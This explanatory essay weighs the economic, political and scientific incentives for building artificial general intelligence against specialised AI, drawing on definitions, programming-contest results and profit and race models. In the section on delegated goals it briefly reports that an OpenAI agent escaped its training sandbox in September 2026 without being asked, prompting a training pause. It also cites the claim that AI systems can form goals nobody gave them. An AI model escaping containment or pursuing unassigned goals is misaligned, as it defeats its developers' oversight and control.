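# How strong the incentives are to build artificial general intelligence

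## What an incentive to build general AI is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as people. Several large companies say they are trying to build it, and many commentators assume that the money and power at stake give them ample reason to. Others doubt this because specialised software already does much of the paid work and because, they argue, nobody wants a machine with its own opinions and goals. In a 2022 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Heather Douglas questioned whether the incentives were even substantial, after another commenter had called them immense.

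### AGI and narrow AI

Narrow AI is an AI system built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as a chess program or software that predicts how proteins fold. Its makers may not foresee everything it does, but they know which kinds of task it can do. Sources disagree about where narrow AI ends and general AI begins. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists ChatGPT among narrow systems and attributes that view to most experts, while the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, uses ChatGPT as his example of general-purpose AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Morris and colleagues sorted systems into "narrow" and "general" in 2023, and that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees and proposed five levels. Degrees suit the question of incentives better because a company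 seldom chooses between building a chess program and a complete AGI, and instead decides whether its next model should handle a few more kinds of work.

The definition of AGI affects how strong the financial incentive to build it appears. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has the best-known commercial definition. Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition nearly guarantees demand, since employers would want such a system unless it cost more than the people it outperformed. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, included cost in its own definition, which requires AGI to do valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". Forecasters often define AGI instead as a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting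 and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) presents Google's definition of AGI alongside OpenAI's. Google's compares AI with people on most cognitive tasks and mentions neither work nor price. The definition in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) is even less tied to the market, since it tests for the mental abilities of a well-educated person and expressly does not try to predict automation. A system could pass that test even if every buyer chose cheaper specialised software instead. Because a cognitive definition does not assume that anybody would pay for AGI, it is the fairer one to use when asking whether they would.

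None of these definitions is precise. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and tools. Aguirre makes a similar objection, and requires "full" AGI to match top experts across essentially all cognitive tasks. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. It could not be judged under the economic family, because there was too little evidence that the systems had replaced labour. One person chose and scored the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates how much the result depends on the wording of the definition, but not whether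 the newest models are AGI.

That wording has had financial consequences. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a major shareholder, once gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI. Leaked documents reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profits, according to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, or in revenue, according to Aguirre. The clause gave Microsoft good reason to want OpenAI's models to improve, but also to hope that nobody would call them AGI. The companies dropped the clause in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

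### Four motives

An incentive to build AGI is a reason to spend money or time on AGI rather than on the best alternative. Its strength depends more on the difference between the two expected returns than on the size of the return from AGI. Suppose a company expects $15 billion back from an AGI project and $14 billion from spending the same sum on specialised tools for banks and hospitals. Its incentive to choose AGI is worth $1 billion, and a small rise in the chance of failure would eliminate it. A government's alternative might be buying submarines, and a young researcher's might be a career in another field.

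Profit is the most familiar motive. Aguirre argues that a company with a general system could try to sell in every sector at once rather than choosing one. He also argues that AGI could replace workers one for one, while less capable tools only make them more productive. Labour costs are a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year. A developer could earn and keep only part of that, and how much has to be calculated separately. Aguirre adds that executives talk about replacing workers more freely in private, but readers can't verify this.

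States want AGI for a different reason, to gain power over other states. Governments speak publicly of economic and scientific leadership, but according to Aguirre, military and intelligence leaders are privately asking how to get AGI first. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) also points to significant military and economic incentives to build systems that act with less human direction. A government that expects little direct gain from AGI may still pay for it because it fears what a rival would do if only the rival had it.

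Scientific curiosity and prestige came earlier than either. Aguirre writes that until around 2020, AI was largely an academic field whose researchers wanted to understand and reproduce intelligence. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes general intelligence as a "meta-capability", one that helps its owner acquire other capabilities, and gives this as the reason AGI tempts its proponents. Being first to build AGI would also bring a kind of fame that building narrower software would not. Today this motive probably matters more for where talented people choose to work than for how much anyone spends on data centres.

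The last incentive is the wish to benefit humanity. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and its *Our principles* promises to resist the concentration of power in a few hands. People pursuing the most advanced systems hope for cures for disease, slower ageing and clean energy. Aguirre suspects that much of this is a wish for power, and that each competitor is convinced it would be the best steward.

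Unlike other motives for building general AI, benevolence can become a reason not to build it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, than surrender human control over the future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports the statement, along with OpenAI's claim that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models that September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause is better evidence of the motive than the statement because it set OpenAI back, though OpenAI is the source for how much. The two executives also want every laboratory to accept common limits, so that cautious ones do not fall behind. In effect, they concede that a company acting on benevolence alone would lose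 ground to those acting on profit.

### Private and social return

The private return on AGI is what the developer gains. The social return is what society as a whole, including the developer, gains or loses. If an AGI found a cheap cure for a common disease, patients would gain years of life and the developer would collect a fee, probably a small fraction of what those years were worth to the patients. The private return can also exceed the social return. Aguirre lists surveillance, job losses and the concentration of power among the harms that companies can impose on everyone else while they keep the revenue.

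A profit-seeking developer responds to its private return, so a huge public benefit is a weak incentive if the developer cannot charge for it, and a huge harm is a weak deterrent unless laws, courts or angry customers make the developer pay for it. OpenAI's older post *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions a cap on shareholders' returns, which was part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Such a cap reduces shareholders' returns most when they would otherwise be largest, which is when AGI succeeds.

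### What spending can and cannot show

AGI-directed spending is money spent with the stated aim of building AGI. Investment in Safe Superintelligence, the start-up that Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, is a clear example, since the aim is in the company's name. AGI-relevant spending is money that brings AGI closer, whatever its stated aim. For example, a firm that buys chips to answer chatbot queries already has paying customers for those queries and might buy the same chips even if it had no interest in AGI, but it can later use them to train a more general model.

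Most large totals combine spending on AGI with spending on other AI, so a large sum spent on AI does not by itself show a strong incentive to build AGI. Talk of AGI can also help raise money. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of imminent AGI sustains investment in data and computing power, and Aguilera Briones describes the term as a marketing and fundraising banner that spread before it had testable content. But an investor who believes the pitch is paying for AGI, even if the seller is mostly building chatbots, and a mistaken expectation can move as much money as a sound one. Spending totals don't show how much investors would have withheld without the promise of AGI, which is the figure needed to settle the matter.

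AGI could also arrive even if the incentive to build it is weak, because general ability can come as a by-product. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), on Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, saw no reason to write a single AI that both translates languages and plays Go. Language models have since weakened the point, at least for work done in text. Aguirre explains that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and the model acquired many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. This happens because the training data contains the results of many different tasks, such as translations, computer programs and legal letters, and a system has to learn something of each task to predict the text well. A customer who wants translations and a customer who wants code can therefore finance the same increasingly general model, even if neither cares about AGI.

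Models gained broad knowledge with little extra effort by learning to predict text. According to Aguirre, long-range planning and independent action lagged behind, and companies now pursue them deliberately. Whether ordinary commercial sales will fund this work too depends on how much customers want machines that act on their behalf.

### Signs of a weak or a strong incentive

The best evidence of an incentive to build AGI comes from cases where a company must choose between building AGI and the next-best use of its money. Turning down a profitable specialised product to pursue generality is good evidence of the incentive, while improving a chatbot is weak evidence because it serves both purposes.

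| Motive | Would count for "weak" | Would count for "strong" |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Customers prefer specialised tools at the same price; developers cut general research when product sales disappoint | Customers pay more for one general system than for the tools it replaces; investors back developers with nothing else to sell |
| State power | Governments buy particular applications and mention AGI only in speeches | Governments budget for AGI by name and keep paying after setbacks |
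| Curiosity and prestige | Researchers leave for specialised work when it pays better | Leading researchers give up better offers to work on AGI |
| Benefit to humanity | Founders decide that narrow systems would bring most of the good, or that AGI is too dangerous | Founders and donors give up returns in order to build it |

Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) interprets the removal of the AGI clause from the companies' contract as a sign that the idea is becoming less important than revenue, infrastructure and market share. That may be right, but two companies that still expected AGI would also have wanted to remove a vague trigger that billions of dollars depended on, so the episode is weak evidence either way.

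A single rich and determined builder might be enough to produce AGI, even if nearly every other firm has little incentive to try. To show that nobody has much reason to build it, one would therefore have to show this for every organisation able to pay.

### Delegated goals and apparent goals

According to Slate Star Codex, a general-purpose agent would need a human-like structure of goals and desires to operate independently, whereas a specialised service only turns inputs into outputs. Much of the doubt about demand for general AI rests on this idea. If it is right, anyone buying the agent's labour would also have to accept its desires, and many buyers might decline.

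A delegated goal is a goal that a user or operator gives to a system for a task, such as booking a trip or finding a fault in a program. Chan and colleagues use the example of a literature review. A user with a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers and write the text, whereas a more agentic system does the searching and compiling itself once it is given the topic. They compare this to the principal-agent relationship in economics, in which one party sets the task and the other works out how to do it. A system does not have to want anything to have a delegated goal. Chan and colleagues describe a goal-directed system as one that acts *as if* somebody had designed it to reach an objective, and they leave aside whether it is conscious.

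An apparent opinion or goal is behaviour that looks to a user like the machine's own, whatever its cause. Aguirre gives the example of ChatGPT refusing to help mix a poison, which resembles an act of will although the refusal is there by design. A chatbot that calls its user's business plan bad displays an apparent opinion. People may differ over whether they would pay to have such behaviour or to remove it.

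The distinction is less clear in long tasks, because a system that works for hours on a delegated goal has to choose intermediate steps that nobody specified. Aguirre goes further, insisting that AI systems can develop goals nobody gave them and that developers train this tendency out of popular models. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's agents escaped its training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, without any customer having asked for this. The escape led to the pause that Constantin describes. Such behaviour makes agents more expensive to supply, but it is poor evidence about whether people want them.

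OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes the product as AI that helps people pursue their own goals. Most of the demand for AGI could therefore remain even if nobody wants a machine with goals of its own. An employer who would never knowingly buy such a machine may still pay a great deal for a system that can complete a month of work from a one-sentence instruction.

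## The argument that specialised AI is enough

The most developed case for a weak incentive is Drexler's (2019) *Reframing Superintelligence*. It argued that people value AI for the services it performs, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability a general system would have. Society also needs a steady supply of new services, which Drexler proposed to get from AI systems that develop other AI systems. They would take a request, design and train a specialised system, test it, release it and improve it with use. A company with access to such a supply would gain little from the extra trouble and risk of building one self-improving agent with all the skills.

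Drexler called the practical incentives for building self-directed agents "surprisingly weak". He expected curiosity and old ambitions to draw researchers towards them. But he thought that military and economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare were stronger motives, and that none of these required such agents.

Drexler was arguing about an opaque agent that rewrites itself and pursues goals in the world, which is narrower than what most people now mean by AGI. He says that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" means much the same as "general" in AGI, and his services include one that coordinates all the others behind a single interface. A customer using that interface would in effect have AGI in the ordinary sense, however many parts it had inside. So if Drexler is right, people still want general ability but have no reason to package it as one agent. He also thought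 that somebody would probably build AGI agents anyway, because so many people want to and because good AI services would make it easier.

### Cost and testing

Other writers base the argument on cost. The forum post *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* points out that most companies using machine learning run simple models, since no competent data scientist uses a sophisticated model where a simple one would do. Larger models also bring diminishing returns. A model's training loss, which measures its prediction errors, usually falls as a power of the model's size. If the exponent were 0.1, for example, each doubling in size would cut the loss by about 7%, from 1.00 to 0.93 and then to 0.87, so each doubling would cost the developer more and reduce the loss by less.

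The post also gives an argument against its own view. The best search engine may earn a hundred times as much as the second best, so an improvement from 97% to 98% could greatly increase a company's profits even if the improvement from 96% to 97% had not. But this is a reason to pay for quality, not generality, because a specialised product can also be the best in its market.

General systems are harder to test than specialised ones. A developer can write tests for a specialised system's few tasks and rerun them before every release, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system meant to do anything, including tasks its developer has never thought of. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for an essay prize on the future of AI, adds that a general system would take longer to train and check, respond more slowly and need thousands of times more computing power. It offers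 to bet that, given equal data, computing power and memory, 1,000 different narrow networks would outperform a single AGI on any real business or military objective, but it reports no trial of the bet.

### People with tools

The forum post also argues from comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do what it is relatively best at, even if one party is better at everything. It supposes that people have the advantage in planning and machines in work such as analysing images on a large scale, and concludes that most firms should hire people and buy technology that complements them.

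Comparative advantage explains how to divide work between a given number of people and machines, but it does not guarantee the people their present wages. Suppose a planner costs $60 an hour and a general system could do the same planning for $5 an hour. The firm might keep the planner if the system's time were scarce and more valuable elsewhere, but it would have no reason to keep the planner if it could rent another copy of the system at the same price. The argument that specialised AI is enough therefore holds for as long as people plan better than machines or cost less, and a developer of AGI is betting that this will stop being true.

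### The missing measure of success

Douglas argued that developers of AGI would have no clear target. In her view, specialised AI had succeeded at screening tissue samples for cancer and predicting how proteins fold partly because success and failure are clear in those tasks, so developers can train a system and keep evaluating it. Nobody has a list of all the cognitive tasks that people care about, and nobody can define success for some of them, such as ethical judgement. She added that people learn what matters through their bodies and emotions, above all emotional pain, and that machines cannot learn this way. AGI might therefore be of little use to anyone, which would weaken the reasons for building it. Douglas said she hoped the argument would discourage people from trying.

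Another participant in the exchange replied that a machine can learn from any reward that maps the state of the world to a value, and gave the example of an AI trained to raise a company's profits in a simulated environment. Profit is a single number, but raising it takes planning and many other abilities. Language models are stronger evidence, since they became broad without anybody having to define breadth. Customers don't have to define it either. A law firm can test a model on contracts and ignore how well it plays chess. Douglas's objection is stronger for work that is hard to score, such as advice on a moral dilemma or a ten-year strategy. Developers lack a good training signal for such work, and customers have little way of telling whether they got what they paid for.

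### Tools or colleagues

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to building artificial colleagues at all. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) wrote, "We're making tools, not colleagues", and added that the world already has more than enough conscious agents. Tools have no rights, and a careless user can't hurt their feelings. An artificial colleague would also be hard to hold responsible. Dennett once challenged his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. He explained that such a robot could not make a credible promise, because it would have so little to lose by breaking one. Locking it up would barely inconvenience it, and taking it apart would not kill it if somebody had kept a copy of its software.

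Dennett was arguing about what people should build, and he did not assume that they would agree. He wanted laws to maintain the distinction between tools and colleagues, including licences for those who operate AI systems and penalties for companies that hide their products' flaws. Such laws would be unnecessary if nobody wanted an artificial colleague. He also expected developers to keep adding human touches and even expert users to "befriend" their tools. His objection is to conscious agents, and the common definitions of AGI do not require consciousness. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online FAQ, answers the claim that customers prefer tools with the example of an AI that could take seed capital and found a company. Plenty of people would presumably want such an AI, whether or not they thought of it as a colleague.

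### Wanting AGI and working on something else

People may want AGI even if few are working on it. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, expected AGI to have enormous value, and asked readers to imagine a million copies of a cancer expert working on the disease without rest. They blamed the slow progress on the short-term rewards for researchers and companies. Academics are paid to publish, and companies raise money with impressive demonstrations or by building systems that beat people at a game. Early versions of AGI would do badly on existing benchmarks, so a team making real progress could look worse than a team that had tuned its software to the test.

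Even a well-funded team could fall into what Voss and Jovanović call the "Narrow AI Trap", in which programmers under pressure for quick results solve a problem with their own ingenuity instead of building a system that could solve it unaided. The pair had a stake in this diagnosis, since they were promoting their own design and thought language models extremely unlikely to grow into AGI. But their point still matters for measuring incentives, because the reward for having AGI could be immense while the reward for next year's work on it is small, and a company that needs money next year will respond to the smaller reward.

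### Why one general model can be cheaper

A specialised system costs less than a general one for a single task, but a general model can cost less for a developer that wants to serve many markets. Suppose a general model costs G to train and A to adapt to each market, while a specialised model costs S to build from scratch. For n markets, the general model is cheaper when G + nA is less than nS, which means n is greater than G / (S − A). With invented figures of $1 billion for G, $1 million for A and $20 million for S, the general model becomes cheaper at 53 markets.

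The general model is usually larger, so it usually costs more to run. If each query costs an extra amount d, and each market sends q queries, the general model is cheaper overall only when n exceeds G / (S − A − qd). An extra cent per query, with a billion queries per market, raises the threshold from 53 markets to 112. At 1.9 billion queries per market, the general model never becomes cheaper, however many markets it serves. General models are therefore cheaper for a wide range of tasks that each come up fairly rarely, and specialised models are cheaper for a few tasks that come up constantly.

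Drexler described a similar economy of scale among copies of one machine. Self-driving cars can pool their experience, so a fleet of N cars gathers experience N times as fast as one car, at 1/N of the learning cost per car. Copying the resulting skill to another car costs no more than a software download. A general language model extends this saving to different tasks.

Slate Star Codex illustrated Drexler's view with physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers did better by making the car, the crane and the gun separately. The analogy is weaker for software. Attaching a crane to a car makes it a worse car, and the manufacturer has to pay for a crane in every copy, whereas a developer can copy a program with an extra skill almost for free. Slate Star Codex also doubted that specialised training could cover everything. For instance, there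 are few past examples to learn from when planning a defence against nuclear attack, and people handle such problems with common sense from thousands of other domains. Drexler accepts that some services will need this breadth of knowledge, but denies that they need to be agents.

### Finance

*BloombergGPT* (2023) introduced a language model of that name, built to test whether training on financial text would improve results on financial tasks. It had 50 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and its developers trained it on a mix of financial and general text. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that BloombergGPT beat three general models, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM, by a wide margin at judging whether financial texts were positive or negative. At picking out names, it averaged 62.63, behind the 64.83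 of BLOOM, which was three and a half times its size.

None of the three was among the strongest general models of 2023. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) tested stronger ones two months later and reported that general models already outperformed specially tuned ones on some tasks. BloombergGPT was not a narrow model either, since it did about as well as similar models on general tests. Its success is therefore much stronger evidence for adding specialised data to a broad model than for building a narrow one.

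### Programming contests

Programming contests allow a closer comparison because hidden tests score every answer. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) covers a general model, a version of it tuned for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), and the general model that followed. The IOI is an annual competition for school pupils with six problems worth 100 points each.

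OpenAI took o1, a general model trained to reason at length before answering, gave it further training on programming and added a procedure that its engineers had designed for the Olympiad. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted no more than 50 solutions per problem. It competed in the 2024 Olympiad under the same conditions as the contestants and scored 213 points, close to the middle of the field. Submitting 50 solutions at random would have earned about 156. On CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests, these changes raised o1's rating from 1673 to 2214, ahead of 98% of competitors.

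The next general model, o3, used no procedure designed for the Olympiad except a simple rule for choosing which 50 solutions to submit. It scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, and an early version reached a CodeForces rating of 2724. During training, o3 also learned some of the techniques that engineers had previously designed by hand, such as writing a slow but reliable program to check the output of a fast one.

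OpenAI's comparison does not isolate the effect of generality. The company also gave o3 newer training data and more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, and it tested o3 on the Olympiad problems after the event. A version of o3 tuned for the contest might have done better still. The result still shows how quickly a specialised system can lose its lead. Tuning gained 541 rating points, and the next general model added another 510. A company that pays for such tuning has to earn the money back before that model comes out. The hand-built procedure in o1-ioi also fits Voss and Jovanović's description of the narrow AI trap, but OpenAI got out of it within one generation of models.

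Researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia have since obtained better results from specialisation. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how they reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad by combining gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, with a contest procedure much like OpenAI's earlier one. The procedure sorts large numbers of solutions into groups and ranks them.

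Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, also changed the models themselves. They trained two models on worked solutions to programming problems: Nemotron-3-Nano, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and Nemotron-3-Ultra, which uses 55 billion of its 550 billion. They also trained Nano with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage each model scored with a single attempt at each problem on the 2025 Olympiad, the 2025 finals of the ICPC (a contest for university teams) and the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark.

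| Model | Tuned for contests by Ficek and colleagues | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | No | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | Yes | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | No | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | Yes | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | No | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

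The small tuned model beat the untuned Ultra on the Olympiad problems and came within three points of it on the other two tests, while using about an eighteenth as many parameters. That saves a lot of computation for anyone who needs many solutions. However, GLM-5.2, a general model, was more accurate than both tuned models on all three tests.

The small model also got most of its skill from a general one. It was trained on 1.2 million worked solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the researchers left these out and used reinforcement learning alone, its Olympiad score rose only from 21.7% to 24.9%.

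With 50 submissions per problem, the small model did much better, scoring 468 points out of 600 against a gold-medal threshold of 438.3. It worked in five rounds, and from the second round on, its prompt included earlier solutions and their scores. The software around a model can likewise record which steps of a plan are complete and pass that record back to the model. This answers the claim in *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* that a model with frozen parameters cannot carry out a plan of several stages because it cannot keep track of which steps it has completed.

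Ficek and colleagues then adapted Ultra for the 2026 Olympiad and ran it during the contest, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 points, and the best human scored 498.27. The organisers did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. This is the best result for a specialised system in any of these comparisons, but it compares the system only with people. A buyer choosing between specialised and general AI would want to see how the strongest general model does on the same problems with the same help.

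### Where specialised systems keep an advantage

Specialised systems are still cheaper to run, at least for tasks that are frequent and easy to score. A bank that sorts millions of similar documents a day has good reason to use the smallest model that does the job. But the Nvidia work suggests that the cheapest way to make such a model is now by using a general model to train it. If so, demand for specialised AI can indirectly create demand for general AI, although the general model's developer profits only if it can charge for this use.

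Specialised AI also keeps some of its advantage in testing. A hospital can get some of the same assurance from a general model by testing it on the one task it has in mind and blocking other uses. But a general model is still harder to test than a simple program, because it can behave unexpectedly in more ways. Where a mistake could kill someone, that may be reason enough to choose the simple program.

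Much paid work consists of tasks that are rare and hard to score. An office manager may have to renegotiate a lease once in five years, settle a quarrel between two suppliers and work out why a delivery went to the wrong country. No company will train a separate model for each of these tasks. An employer who wants to automate them has to buy a general system, or wait until somebody builds one.

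## What a developer of general AI could earn and keep

An employer's willingness to pay for a general system gives a company reason to build one only if the company can keep enough of the money to cover its costs and the risk of failure. A developer that cares only about profit should invest when

p·k·V − C − L > N

Here p is the chance of success, and V is the value that a successful system creates for everyone. The share of V that the developer keeps after paying to run the system is k, which economists call appropriability. C is the cost of development, which the developer pays whether or not it succeeds. L is what the developer expects to pay for harm the system does, and N is the profit it could make by spending the same money on the best narrow alternative.

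### A worked example

In this illustration, the world's income from work is $60 trillion a year, and a general system does 10% of that work, worth $6 trillion. If the developer keeps 5% of the value, it earns $300 billion a year, or $3 trillion over ten years. With L and N at zero and no discounting of later earnings, spending $100 billion breaks even at a 3.3% chance of success. If rivals cut the developer's share to 0.5%, it earns $300 billion over the ten years, and the break-even chance rises to 33%.

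The labour-income figure is about right. Economists usually estimate that workers receive between half and two-thirds of income, which is $50 trillion to $67 trillion in a world economy of about $100 trillion. The choice within that range matters much less than other changes to the example.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance if the developer keeps 5% | Break-even chance if it keeps 0.5% |
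|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 33% |
| Labour income is $50 trillion | 4% | 40% |
| Narrow projects would earn a profit of $20 billion | 4% | 40% |
| Earnings run from year 6 to year 15, discounted at 10% a year | 8.7% | 87% |
| Development costs $500 billion | 17% | Impossible |

A developer that keeps 0.5% needs good odds of success even in the easiest case, while one that keeps 5% could find the investment worthwhile even if almost all its other assumptions were wrong. Disagreements about k, the share the developer keeps, therefore matter more than disagreements about the size of the world's wage bill.

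### The value of the work

Aguirre argues that replacing a worker is worth far more to a buyer than helping one. As he describes the companies' thinking, few people will pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but an employer will pay that much for a system that makes an employee unnecessary. He concludes that even a fraction of the world's labour costs would bring in trillions of dollars a year. But the fractions involved would have to be large. A developer that kept 5% of the value of its system's work would earn $1 trillion a year only if the system did a third of the world's paid work. If the system did 10% of that work, the developer would have to keep 17% of the value to earn the same amount.

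Some of Aguirre's evidence also fits narrow AI. He quotes the start-up investor Y Combinator, which has asked founders for "vertical AI agents" that do a job entirely instead of making workers more efficient. A vertical agent is built for a particular industry. The request suggests that investors see money in replacing labour, but a company could pursue some of that money without building AGI, so the request adds to N as well as to V.

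The largest estimates of V come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Its *GATE* (2025) models an economy in which investment pays for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks and supply more digital workers for each one. Output grows, and some of it pays for more AI. Epoch AI reports that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the model's simulations was $25 trillion. That is fifty times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, which was to be spread over several years.

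The $25 trillion is what a benevolent planner in *GATE* would invest to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption, so it is not a guide to what one company should spend. The planner counts all the benefits, and in the basic version it knows in advance how much automation the computing power will bring, so both k and p in the profit formula are close to 1. One optional add-on makes the planner ignore some of the wider benefits of research, and another makes the returns uncertain. Epoch AI expects either one to reduce investment.

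V may also be too high. Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* assumes software can perfectly replace people in every task, although much work would also need robots, and that it unrealistically devotes 20% of world output to AI from the start. But the model also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would raise growth further. An episode of the podcast Empiricrafting, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, treated the default projection of 23% world growth in 2027 with open disbelief. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed *GATE* for Epoch AI, called several of its cost assumptions controversial but valued it as a starting point for argument. Epoch AI presents the results as what would follow from the assumptions, not as its own forecast. At most, *GATE* supports the claim that if AI can do nearly all work, society has reason to invest far more than anyone has committed. A company has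 the same reason only if it can keep enough of the gain.

### The share a developer keeps

Suppose a person charges $60 for an hour of legal work that a general AI system can do at a cost of $1. The only company selling such a system could charge $50, keep $49 and save the client $10. If another company offers an equally good system, each has reason to undercut the other, and the price can fall close to $1. The client then gets nearly all of the $59 in savings.

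A low price therefore makes AGI more valuable but does not necessarily raise the developer's income. Aguirre describes AGI as the combined talent of the ten most capable people one knows, working for less than the minimum wage. If a developer charged a tenth of the wages its system replaced, it could take in at most $600 billion for work that now costs $6 trillion, before paying for chips and electricity.

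Competition can also come from companies that give away open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once such a model matches the leading developer's, any firm with enough chips can sell access to it without having to recover the cost of training it, so the leading developer can charge a high price only while its own model is better. Aguirre noted in 2025 that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had said it planned to develop AGI and release it openly.

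The worked example depends heavily on the length of the lag. A developer that keeps 5% of the value for one year, and almost nothing after that, earns $300 billion. That is 0.5% of the value created over ten years, so a one-year lead produces the pessimistic case. A four-month lead earns $100 billion, which covers the outlay only if success is certain. Both sums are generous, because employers would need time to reorganise their work, so the system would not take over 10% of it on the first day. The developer could renew its lead by training a better model, but it would have to pay for development again.

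Results from programming contests suggest that some leads are short. Nvidia's researchers reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in the same year that OpenAI reported doing so with o3. But they used an open-weight model that OpenAI had released, and the problems were different, so this doesn't show how quickly an outsider can catch up. Nvidia later built a small model that gained most of its skill from another company's model. That is more troubling for a developer hoping to protect its investment, because a rival could use the same method on any system whose answers it can buy.

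A developer can still keep more of its earnings than the presence of a free competitor would suggest. It may hold years of a customer's records, or have staff who know how to fit the system into a hospital's routines. A shortage of chips could also keep prices up. If every company had the same model but there were only enough chips to do a tenth of the work customers wanted, the price would stay well above the running cost. The owner of the chips would collect much of the difference, and so might the manufacturer that sold them. A developer that rents its computing power could therefore lose most of the value of AGI even if customers paid high prices.

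### A long and uncertain project

The formula treats development as a single investment, but a company pays in stages and can stop. Economists analyse such decisions with real-options models, which value the right to wait or continue much like a financial option. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) models a developer that pays a constant research cost while its potential profit from a launch rises suddenly with breakthroughs and falls suddenly with failures or new regulations. The developer launches when that profit reaches a threshold, which rises with its total spending so far, including interest.

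Interest makes long projects disproportionately expensive. At 5% a year, a developer that spends $10 billion annually will have run up a bill of about $130 billion after ten years and $344 billion after twenty. Gries and Naudé conclude that AGI would take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs, leaving governments and very large firms such as Google and Alibaba, but they don't estimate what it would cost. Their model also subtracts past research spending from the gain from launching, although a company can't recover that money by waiting, so it may exaggerate how long a developer would wait to launch. Still, their conclusion is plausible for any project that needs many years of spending before it earns anything. A start-up can take on such a project only if its investors are patient or it has something to sell along the way.

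### Races in which everyone pays

Several companies may pursue AGI at once, and the losers don't get their money back. Economists call this an all-pay contest. In one simple version, a team that spends x while its rival spends y wins with probability a·x / (b + x + y), where a is the highest chance of winning that the team's technology allows and b is the difficulty of the research. Because b is in the denominator, even a team with no rival can spend heavily and fail.

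Suppose each team wants the best chance of winning it can get without expecting to lose money. If the prize is W, a team that spends anything expects a loss once total spending by both sides exceeds a·W − b. With a prize of $1 trillion and a difficulty (b) of $100 billion, that limit is $400 billion for a leader with a = 0.5 and $300 billion for a weaker rival with a = 0.4. The leader spends the full $400 billion, has a 40% chance of winning and expects to break even. The rival stays out because it would expect to lose money at any level of spending. For example, spending $50 billion would give it a 3.6% chance of winning, worth only $36 billion.

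So when the winner takes everything, only the most competitive team enters, or several teams if they are equally competitive. But if the leader cares about profit, it spends less, which lets the rival enter too. With the same figures, the rival spends $220 billion for a 22% chance of winning, and the leader spends $80 billion for a 10% chance. The leader's expected profit is $20 billion, compared with $153 billion if it had no rival. A competitor that wants the prestige of building AGI, or believes that only it can build AGI safely, can therefore eliminate most of the profit that others could expect.

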